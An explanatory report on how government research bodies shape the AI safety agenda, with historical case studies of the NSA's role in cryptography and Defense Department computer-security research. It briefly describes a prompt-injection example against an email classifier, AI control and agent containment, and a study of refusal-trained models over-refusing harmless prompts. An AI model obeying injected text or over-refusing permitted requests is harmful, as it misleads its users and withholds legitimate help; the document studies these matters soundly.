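# How Government Research Laboratories Change the Problem Agenda of AI Safety

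## What a problem agenda is and how a government laboratory can change it

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or the pursuit of aims nobody intended. Universities, nonprofit organisations and AI companies built the field, and governments have moved into it since 2023. Britain and the United States each founded an institute to test advanced models, and the US Defense Department's research agency drew up a list of problems for universities to work on. The US Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories include the nuclear weapons laboratories, is also spending more on AI. These bodies employ some researchers, pay others, and control things that others need, such as secret information or early access to models. They can therefore affect which questions researchers study, although it is harder to establish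 by how much.

### Agendas, patrons and missions

A field's problem agenda is the set of questions its researchers treat as worth working on, and the priority they give each one. Most of it is unwritten, but it shows in the topics supervisors suggest to students and the proposals applicants think they can get funded.

In the 1930s, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote a book on seventeenth-century England that examined how scientists choose problems. Harriet Zuckerman, in *The Other Merton Thesis* (online 2008), argues that readers remember the book for its thesis about Puritanism and neglect its chapters on problem choice. In a 1938 passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton argued that forces outside science may suggest the general type of problem, but that work on it then raises many further problems, which explain most short-term shifts of attention. So a funder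 may well choose the topic but have little control over what researchers do with it a few years later.

A patron is a body that pays for research or controls something researchers need, such as data, computers or access to models. Patrons can be government bodies, companies or charities. A mission agency is a government body that funds or does research to serve its own task, such as defence or code-breaking. How closely the research must serve that task varies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for much early AI work with few conditions. Congress later pressed it to fund "mission-oriented" research instead, as *Man and Machine* (2013) recounts. A researcher's freedom to choose topics is also a matter of degree, and *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?* treats it that way, taking a typical German professor as its case.

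### How governments came into AI safety

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined 7,187 documents from US defence funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023, and described the Defense Department as arguably the first major investor in AI. Well before 2023, the department was paying for work that now counts as AI safety, such as methods for explaining a model's decisions.

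The civilian institutes date from November 2023, when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute. According to the wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the American one was announced at the AI safety summit Britain hosted that month. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June, the date of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). SSTI reported that the department adjusted CAISI's priorities at the same time so that it could serve as industry's main point of contact in the government.

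In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's website now calls CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the center's assessments from mid-2026 still use the name CAISI.

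The defence sector again set research problems in *AI Forge* (2026), a set of 15 research challenges that DARPA drew up with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. The challenges cover interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings), AI control, and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working correctly under deliberate attack).

It is hardest to say when the national laboratories entered AI safety. Much of the Energy Department's new AI work falls under its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. Giella reports a recent round of awards covering 12 projects, and NIST joined the mission in August with efforts on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Little of this work is safety research. CAISSI's task list is a more direct link to safety, since NIST names the Energy Department there among the agencies that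 help develop evaluation methods and carry out tests.

### One question, asked three ways

Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests. Did the training work?

For a company, that question mostly means whether the model is ready to ship. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on testing AI, gives "market readiness" as one reason organisations test. The company needs the model to refuse dangerous requests often enough, and harmless ones rarely enough, to keep its customers, and it needs to know whether the model does this before the launch date.

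A university researcher is more likely to ask why the method behaves as it does. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) starts from a known side effect, that models trained this way also refuse harmless requests. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10%. The paper explains this with a quantity K^t(x′, x), which measures how similar two prompts are at training step t. Training the model to refuse a toxic prompt x also makes it more likely to refuse similar prompts. Toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic stayed highly similar throughout training, so the model learned to refuse both. A developer could use that finding, but it would not settle whether to launch a model.

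A defence agency asks whether an AI system's refusals hold under attack. DARPA describes an opponent that learns a system's weaknesses by interacting with it over time, and that may be an AI probing it thousands of times per second. An average refusal rate is a poor measure of security against such an opponent, because if one phrasing in a hundred thousand gets through, the attacker will find it and keep using it.

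More than one kind of institution works on each of these questions. Companies attack their own models, and defence agencies pay for explanations. Institutions differ in which question they put first and what they would count as an answer, so it matters who sets the order.

### The vocabulary of checking

Most government work on AI safety involves checking systems, and an example helps distinguish the terms for this. A benefits office might buy a program to label incoming emails "urgent" or "routine". The contract requires the program to agree with an experienced clerk on at least 95% of a fixed sample of messages and to label each in less than a second.

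Verification checks whether the program meets this specification, and validation checks whether the specification fits the office's needs. If the sample came from the summer but the urgent winter mail is about broken heating, the program could pass verification and fail validation. As NIST points out, validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, and the developer of a general-purpose model often has neither.

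Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property, usually with a computer checking the proof. An engineer might prove that the code around the model never deletes an email, whatever label the model gives it. Proving that the label is always right would require verifying the model itself, and NIST considers formal verification of large models not generally achievable.

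NIST uses "evaluation" for all such judgements and treats testing as one method among several. In AI safety the word usually means something narrower, a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. An evaluation of the email program might measure whether it tends to rank fluent writers above people who write poorly.

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, for instance by hiding a line in an email that tells the program to mark the email urgent. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as a structured effort to find flaws, often in collaboration with the developer. People also use the word loosely for any test of an AI system. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that red-teaming is a single phase of a longer process. Even if every attack fails for a week, other attackers might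 succeed.

Assurance is the production of evidence that justifies relying on a system for a stated use. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, refers to "justified confidence" that a system operates in context as claimed. For the email program, the evidence would include the test scores, the proof and the red team's log. A safety case organizes such evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. The definition of assurance can also affect which problems people prioritize. The one in NIST's *System Assurance* requires a system to be free of exploitable vulnerabilities, so anyone who adopts it has to consider attackers from the start.

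### Problems added, redefined and dropped

A patron can add a problem to a field's agenda, redefine an existing one, or lead researchers to drop one. One of AI Forge's challenges is to contain an AI agent so that it can't leak data between different levels of secrecy. This is plausibly an added problem, since a university with no secret data had little reason to raise it.

A redefinition keeps a problem's name but changes what counts as an acceptable answer. DARPA wants "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that the people running a system can act on. For AI agents, it proposes shifting from explaining why a model produced a given token (a word or part of a word) to explaining why the system took a given sequence of actions. DARPA also redefines AI control. Safety researchers generally use the term for limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is not aligned, that is,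 even if it does not pursue what its developers or users intend. DARPA uses it for any technique for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which includes much of alignment. A count of papers by keyword would miss this sort of change.

A problem missing from one institution's list has been dropped only if others stop working on it too. Bias, for example, does not appear among the six risk domains in UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* or in CAISSI's task list. But NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* still includes the mitigation of harmful bias among the characteristics the agency wants to measure, and university researchers can study bias without either institute's permission.

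Stem-cell research shows how much the effect of a government restriction depends on other sources of support. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, compare two studies of such restrictions. In 2001 the US government barred federal funding for work on new lines of human embryonic stem cells but did not restrict other funding. Research with such cells declined until 2003, then recovered between 2004 and 2007 thanks to international collaboration and elite universities with their own funds. French law covered all such research, whoever funded it, so French scientists could not avoid the restrictions, and their work stayed smaller in scale and more fragmented than Britain's.

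### Six means of influence

DARPA says it intends AI Forge to help inform the research agenda and steer the wider AI community. That intention doesn't show that the agenda changed, and even a change that follows a policy may have another cause. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1989 Spanish scheme that paid academics more for publishing in international journals. Publications rose, and one team credited the scheme, but critics then found a similar rise among researchers it did not cover. Testing whether any of the means below changes the agenda requires a similar comparison with researchers it did not affect.

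Grants attract researchers' attention. In a Pew Research Center survey, 76% of scientists said that the incentive to work where funding is readily available has too much influence on the direction of research. But applicants also relabel what they were already doing, which Gläser and Laudel call window dressing. They cite a comparison in which Dutch researchers used priority programmes to expand the favoured specialties, while Canadian researchers used the same kind of funding to continue existing work.

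Good evidence would therefore compare what grant-holders studied before and after the award with what similar researchers without the grant studied. The evidence would be stronger if grant-holders stayed with the topic after the money ended. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to a request for information, which show interest among universities but not a change in what they study. Researchers also influence funders. Widder and colleagues describe "mutual enlistment", in which researchers' promises shape the calls that then fund them, so a match between a call and later papers may mean that the funder followed the field. Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests that funders who want a real shift probably need to do more than target money, for example by tolerating changes mid-project.

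**In-house research.** A government laboratory can assign its own staff to any problem it chooses. UK AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In-house research immediately adds to the total work on a problem, but it changes other groups' priorities only if they take the problem up. The best sign of such a change would be follow-up work by groups that receive no support from the laboratory but use its formulation of the problem. Downloads and citations are weaker signs, since people cite plenty of work that never changes their plans.

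**Access to models or classified knowledge.** CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, under agreements described in CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AI Forge offers university teams large-scale computing and advanced models. An agency that knows how real attackers work can also pose problems that outsiders did not know existed. If access matters, people who have it should raise new questions before comparable researchers who don't. For classified knowledge, it may not be possible to test this until the files are opened.

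**Standards.** A body that defines terms and measurements influences even people it doesn't fund. NIST (2025) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST also announced that it is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do.

DARPA is the best-documented precedent. It made shared tasks with common scoring the norm in AI, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits this with helping to move the field from hand-written symbols and rules towards machine learning. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier period of "patient money" without deliverables. Some regretted that funding later passed over ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks. These are the recollections of people with a stake in how this history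 is told.

A rival explanation for any such shift is that the winning methods were better. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays Koch and Peterson's argument that several older approaches faded after about 2014, partly because benchmarks suit deep learning, whose scores rise with scale. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether researchers also abandoned methods that did poorly on the official measure but well on others.

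**Hiring.** According to UK AISI, its chief technology officer came from OpenAI and its interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Recruits can take up new problems when they join the institute, or they can bring their former employer's priorities with them. Comparing their publications before and after the move would help show which happened. It would also matter whether their old teams continued the work without them, and whether staff who later leave for universities keep working on the institute's problems.

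**Limits on publication.** UK AISI states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and it withholds the details of its work on dual-use science, which studies the risk that models with strong scientific skills help people do harm. Universities that take defence money try to avoid such limits. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, Widder and colleagues report, and by default requires that researchers be free to publish the results. It allows restricted work in its semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in academic departments. The effect of secrecy on an agenda is hard to observe because the evidence is the absence of papers. One sign would be fewer open publications near a restricted topic while the number of people working on it grows. Interviews could then establish whether researchers who need publications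 for their careers had avoided the topic.

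## Cryptography and the US National Security Agency

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping messages secret and for checking who sent them. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government, had a near-monopoly on serious US research in the subject. Within a few years an open academic field grew up outside the agency. The NSA reviewed other agencies' grants to academic cryptographers, made grants of its own, asked to see papers before publication and influenced standards. It has since declassified part of its internal history of the period, so its aims can be compared with the results.

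### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, began work on an encryption method for federal agencies to use on unclassified data. NSA was the natural designer, but it feared that people who learned to crack an NSA cipher might be able to attack its other systems, as Landau explains in *Standing the Test of Time* (2000). NBS invited proposals from the public instead. IBM, which was already working on encryption for cash machines, sent in the only serious one. NBS published the design in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

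DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit secret key. It splits each block in half and puts the halves through 16 rounds. In each round it combines one half with some of the key bits, feeds the result into eight substitution tables, known as S-boxes, and uses their output to change the other half. Each S-box looks up a four-bit output for a six-bit input. The security of DES depends on the S-boxes because every other step is linear, and an attacker could break a wholly linear cipher by solving linear equations.

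Critics objected that the key was too short and that nobody would say how the designers had chosen the S-boxes. They suspected that the NSA had influenced both.

### The dispute over key length

Someone who has a piece of text in both plain and encrypted form can find a DES key by trying every possibility. There are 2^56 keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing one key per microsecond, for a total of 10^12 keys a second. A full search would take

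7.2 × 10^16 ÷ 10^12 = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours,

and on average the machine would find the key in half that time. They put the cost at $20 million. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls that his first estimate had been $650 million for a machine that took a week.

Each extra bit doubles the search, so the same machine would need 213 days for a 64-bit key and less than five minutes for a 48-bit one. IBM had started from 64 bits. According to the declassified history, on which Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) draws, NSA tried to persuade IBM to accept 48 before they compromised on 56. IBM said its engineers wanted eight of the 64 bits for error checking, which may also be true but doesn't explain why NSA would ask for 48. In 1979 NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, publicly called it "totally false" that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it. The history deserves more weight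 than his speech, since NSA had no obvious reason to invent a request that contradicted its own director.

Inman later said the aim was encryption that would protect people and companies against competitors, but not against a country with dedicated codebreakers. NSA therefore wanted an upper limit on the strength of a public standard, while Diffie and Hellman saw no need for one.

In August 1976, NBS asked a workshop of industry and government experts about the search machine. They estimated that a one-day search would cost several tens of millions of dollars and would not be possible before 1990 (Meissner 1976, *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*). The argument continued at a second workshop that September, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) describe in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*. Walter Tuchman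 of IBM thought that the machine would cost about ten times Hellman's figure and that nobody would try to build it. Hellman pointed out that the time needed for a computation was falling tenfold every five years.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine to search for DES keys for less than $250,000. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying a quarter of the possible keys. The critics were right that computing power would defeat DES, but they expected it too soon. If costs had fallen at Hellman's rate, the $20 million machine of 1977 would have cost $250,000 by about 1987. The 1998 machine was 11 times slower than the 1977 design. The official forecast of 1990 or later was more accurate, at least for machines the public knows about.

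### The S-boxes and the suspected back door

At the September workshop, Tuchman said that IBM had inadvertently used classified design principles and that NSA had asked the company not to reveal them. John Scantlin, whose firm wanted to use DES for large money transfers, feared that the tables concealed a trap door, a weakness that only someone who knew of it could exploit. A researcher from Bell Labs recommended random tables instead. Branstad and colleagues report that most participants nevertheless accepted IBM's assurance that the tables' structure made the cipher stronger, and that the consensus was to adopt the standard.

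Evidence on the tables came in the 1990s. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers of this type. The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages, m and m′, that differ in a chosen way. Let ⊕ stand for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. DES combines both messages with the same key bits k, so the key drops out of the difference:

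(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing the key. For any given input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 conceivable output differences. If the output differences were evenly distributed, each would occur for two of the 32 pairs. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from DES in which one output difference occurs for eight of the 32, so an attacker who predicts it is right one time in four. The attacker combines such predictions from round to round, collects an enormous number of encrypted pairs, and picks out those whose final difference fits the prediction. Those pairs reveal key bits from the last round.

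Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, disclosed that the team knew of this attack by 1974 and had built DES to withstand it. Under one design rule, no output difference may occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. A chain of predicted differences through n S-boxes therefore holds with a probability of at most about (1/4)^n, and other rules ensure that every chain passes through many S-boxes. The target would have to encrypt about 2^47 chosen messages for the attack to work, so trying every key on one's own machine is easier. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the published tables against his rules. Landau notes that Biham and Shamir had also found almost every variation on DES they tried to be weaker than the original.

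Accounts differ on who deserves the credit for strengthening DES. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES*, on Schneier on Security, that NSA altered the algorithm, and infers that the agency was two decades ahead of academic research. Coppersmith credits IBM's team, with technical advice from NSA, and Tuchman insisted in 1976 that the published cipher was exactly what IBM had submitted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) takes the middle position that some changes NSA suggested appear to have strengthened DES. The designers' secret knowledge seems not to have included linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published in the 1990s and which needs only 2^43 messages to break DES.

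Secrecy kept an important research problem out of public research for about 16 years, regardless of who designed the tables. After discussions with NSA, IBM decided not to publish the attack because it believed that publication would weaken the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

### A letter, two secrecy orders and a fight over grants

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman introduced public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. This let strangers communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key. The next year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium with several papers on cryptography. It received a letter warning that the talks might expose it and the speakers to prosecution under arms-export law.

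Joseph Meyer, who signed the letter, gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The BBC's *Geeks v government* describes the letter as coming from the agency, but Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a history written for the National Academies, cites a Senate committee's finding that Meyer acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. But Hellman presented his students' papers because Stanford's lawyer thought the university would find it harder to justify paying a student's legal costs than Hellman's.

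The government did act on patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not say how long the order would last or how to appeal it. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them that same year.

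Grants gave NSA a less public way to influence research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much of the academic work, and in 1975 one of its grantees asked whether NSA alone had the legal authority to fund cryptography. NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea. In May 1977 NSF nevertheless agreed to send NSA its cryptography proposals for review, on condition that NSF could disregard any objection NSA did not explain.

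Reviewing a research proposal depends on guessing what the researcher will find. NSA had let through a proposal from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who went on to develop the RSA public-key system with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. According to the declassified history, Rivest's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Inman then got the Office of Naval Research, which had also paid for the work, to promise to coordinate such grants with NSA.

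In 1980 Inman wrote to NSF about new proposals from Rivest and Adleman. NSA believed that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men seek NSA support instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified. According to the National Research Council, NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, but a White House-level decision left both agencies funding it.

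NSF funded Adleman that December, with a clause requiring him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT refused the same wording for Rivest, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography results to NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated new language, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. NSA started its own unclassified grants programme, which made its first award in fiscal 1982.

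NSA failed to take over the projects in these two disputes, mainly because another funder was willing to pay for them, much as private money let American stem-cell research recover after 2001. NSA's known failures may not be typical, however. Funding agencies rarely have to explain a rejection, so there would be little record of a proposal that was rejected partly because of NSA. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, says that NSA tried to stop NSF from giving him an early-career award in 1996. He knows this only because the NSF programme manager refused and was annoyed enough to tell him.

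### Voluntary review before publication

At NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They recommended instead that NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. Authors could refuse, and could ignore any changes NSA proposed. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that a voluntary system could be a step towards a compulsory one, and that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems.

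By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It judged two of them sensitive, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

The National Research Council found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research and noted that NSA had asked for only a few changes. The small number of requests is weak evidence on its own, because it doesn't account for researchers who stayed out of the scheme or chose safer topics. The later growth of the field is better evidence, since it is hard to reconcile with widespread fear. The council described the scheme as still in effect in 1996, but Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart after about a decade, as uses for cryptography multiplied.

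Wallerstein cautioned that other fields might not be able to copy the arrangement. Cryptography was vastly smaller than AI research is now, with only a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to judge each one.

### How DES trained a field

Schneier credits the publication of DES with creating the modern academic discipline, and says that the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break it or to understand NSA's changes. They now had a real cipher to study, one that NSA had endorsed as secure, and the suspicion of a back door motivated them. Diffie remembers that his paper with Hellman on the search machine "started a game" in which one researcher after another published a cheaper or faster design.

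DES may have contributed to public-key cryptography. In autumn 1974 Diffie heard that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that NSA would not want a strong cipher that it couldn't read, but would be badly embarrassed if someone caught it endorsing a weak one. Thinking about that dilemma led him to trap-door ciphers and, he says, "perhaps ultimately" to public keys. But he was already working on cryptography, and Hellman's stated reason for the research was that businesses were starting to send sensitive data between computers. The need to protect such data would probably have produced an academic field even without DES, though perhaps later and with different first problems.

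If so, NSA's largest effect on the agenda was unintended. It had wanted less public research on code-breaking, but the standard it helped produce became the main subject of that research.

### From closed standards to open competitions

Standards offered NSA more control than grants did, because companies hesitate to build products around a method that the government hasn't approved. In 1987 Congress put NIST in charge of security standards for unclassified federal computers, with NSA as technical adviser. Two years later the agencies formed a joint working group with three members from each. Landau (2014) uses the group's minutes in *Under the Radar* to show how the arrangement worked. NIST wanted to adopt RSA for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. But RSA can also encrypt, and NSA did not want to encourage its use. After 18 meetings in 13 months, the NIST members complained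 to their director that the disagreement was about policy and that further technical discussion would achieve little. NIST eventually lengthened the keys in NSA's alternative and adopted it.

An official standard could still fail. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypted telephones under which the government would hold copies of the keys. Almost all of the 320 public comments were negative, but NIST approved the standard anyway. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper phones to start the market, but other buyers bought fewer than 8,000.

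NIST used a far more open process to replace DES. In 1997 it called for candidates for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and 15 submissions, from ten countries, met its requirements. The teams then spent two years attacking each other's designs. At the first public meeting, rival cryptographers found a flaw in Magenta, the entry from German Telecom. NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians. Landau observes that differential and linear cryptanalysis often determined the finalists' operations and number of rounds. Every serious entry had to resist differential cryptanalysis, which NSA had wanted to keep secret in the 1970s.

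NIST used the same format for hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. Researchers had found weaknesses in SHA-1, an NSA design, and in 2004 Schneier on Security suggested that NSA had not known about the latest weaknesses. NIST opened a competition for a successor in 2007, received 64 entries and in 2012 chose Keccak, which became SHA-3. In 2016 NIST called for methods that would withstand attack by quantum computers, and it published the first three standards in 2024. Researchers had studied one candidate, SIKE, for years before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it on an ordinary computer in 2022.

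These competitions are strong evidence that a government body can coordinate a field without paying most of the people in it. Researchers in many countries worked on the same designs, to the same requirements and deadlines. There is weaker evidence that NIST made them care about problems they would otherwise have neglected. Cryptographers were holding conferences on quantum-resistant methods a decade before the 2016 call, so in that case NIST concentrated and sped up existing work.

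### Dual_EC_DRBG and the loss of trust

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing several random-number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. Encryption software uses such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but very hard to work backwards to find the number. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It publishes most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ as its random output, and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output, trying about 65,000 possibilities for the few bits that the generator holds back, and then compute

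d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the next secret number, which determines all later output. Whoever picked the two points could easily have picked them so as to know d. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007, but the generator stayed in the standard.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that NSA had put a back door into a NIST standard, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG that month and removed it the following year. Nobody has published the number d, so the public evidence consists of the leaked documents and the design itself. Landau, who is generally sympathetic to NSA's efforts to secure private communications, accepts that the agency promoted an algorithm that was insecure at least against NSA's own eavesdroppers.

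NSA would not explain certain numbers in DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The numbers in DES turned out to make it stronger, while those in Dual_EC_DRBG almost certainly hid a weakness. By the 2000s many cryptographers knew that suspicion of the DES numbers had been mistaken, which was a reason to give the agency the benefit of the doubt. They had much less reason to do so after the leaks of 2013. The next year Corrigan-Gibbs described trust between academic cryptographers and NSA as "at its nadir". The leaks also made it more urgent to research how to detect or prevent deliberate sabotage of encryption, a problem that Adam Young and Moti Yung had raised in 1996. In 2014 Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway published a study of how well ordinary encryption holds up when someone subverts the software for mass surveillance.

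### Rogaway's critique

In a 2015 lecture, Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued more broadly that academic cryptographers had neglected the protection of people against surveillance, partly because of who paid them. The Snowden documents had shown that ordinary people had almost no privacy online, and he considered this a failure of his field.

Rogaway's main example is secure messaging, meaning communication that hides even who is talking to whom. In 1981 David Chaum proposed a solution in which a series of servers each remove one layer of encryption and shuffle the messages before passing them on. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a mathematical definition of secure encryption. The two papers had similar citation counts when Rogaway checked, 4,481 and 3,818. But the ten most-cited papers that build on Goldwasser and Micali appeared mainly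 at the leading conferences on cryptography and theoretical computer science, while none of the ten most-cited that build on Chaum appeared at any of the same venues. Rogaway doesn't think the mathematics explains this split, because cryptographers readily took up other problems that were harder to define precisely.

He went through the proceedings of CRYPTO, a leading conference, by hand to show the influence of money. From 2000 to 2010, less than 15% of the papers that acknowledged external US funding acknowledged the Defense Department. That share reached 25% in 2011 and 65% from 2012 to 2015. He added that the NSA advises other defence agencies on their cryptography grants.

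These figures show that the field had come to depend on defence money, but not that the money caused the neglect. The dates are evidence against that, because by Rogaway's account cryptographers had been ignoring Chaum's problem since the 1980s, and the defence share was still small in 2010. Funders may also have been responding to researchers' existing interests. One of the grants he cites came from a DARPA programme on computing with encrypted data, a topic already attracting enormous effort after a breakthrough by Craig Gentry.

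Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, is an awkward case for Rogaway because DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the State Department all helped pay for it. He replies that a large bureaucracy has conflicting aims, and some officials can support Tor while others would like to subvert it. That is plausible, but it also means one can't predict a project's direction from Defense Department funding alone.

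Others questioned whether cryptographers were to blame. Computational Complexity's *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016) asked whether the failure might lie in computer security in general, or in getting good research into use, though its author tended to agree with Rogaway. One reader answered that there was little technology to put into use. Rogaway had also criticised differential privacy, a method of adding noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual, for assuming that the organisation holding the data can be trusted. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, told him that in one version people keep their own data. Rogaway accepted this but expected that organisations would nearly always choose to collect the data centrally.

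Rogaway urged cryptographers to think twice about taking military funds. *Non-DoD crypto funding* (Carboni, 2015) quotes a response from Henry Baker, who noted that Rogaway had tenure and asked how a young researcher was supposed to find money elsewhere. Baker's question challenges the advice but supports part of the diagnosis. In 1980 Adleman could turn down NSA funding because NSF was willing to fund him, and a researcher with no other funder could not have done the same.

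## Computer security and the US Defense Department

The Defense Department wanted more public research on computer security, whereas the NSA mostly wanted less on cryptography. The one problem the department had in mind was how to keep secrets of different classification levels on a single computer shared by people with different clearances. For almost 20 years, that problem largely defined what researchers meant by a secure system.

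### One computer, several levels of secrecy

Early computers ran one job after another, so an agency could protect secret data by locking the machine in a vault. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided much of the money for them. In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of formal verification and the US military, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) note that users reading each other's data was not a major concern at MIT, where much of the early work took place. The engineers there mainly had to stop one program from overwriting another's memory.

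The military's problem was harder. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, whose flights were mostly unclassified. Occasionally it had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. The command wanted to handle both kinds of flight on one mainframe, even though some users had no clearance.

In 1967 the department set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. In its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force concluded that existing technology could protect a system if all its users had clearances and worked at guarded terminals, but not if the system was open to uncleared users on unprotected lines. The task force called for research on how to protect open systems, but few researchers could read the report because the department had classified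 it Confidential, although by the task force's own account it contained nothing that a well-stocked technical library lacked. Ware wrote in a foreword to the 1979 reissue that industry and civilian agencies generally had no access to the original. ARPA declassified it in 1975.

The Air Force wanted solutions, and Major Roger Schell commissioned a second panel to plan the research. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, built the plan around a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the machine. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. The panel reasoned that even if a team failed, nobody would know whether the system was secure.

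The panel recommended a mechanism that would check every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for that. Schell proposed putting all the checks into a small "security kernel" at the centre of the operating system, so that nobody would have to trust the rest. The first demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions.

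The panel also complained that ARPA's projects pursued whatever interested the researchers and did not combine into an effort to solve the Air Force's problem. From 1972 to 1976 the Air Force paid for work on that problem at Case Western Reserve University and at MITRE, a research contractor.

### No reading up, no writing down

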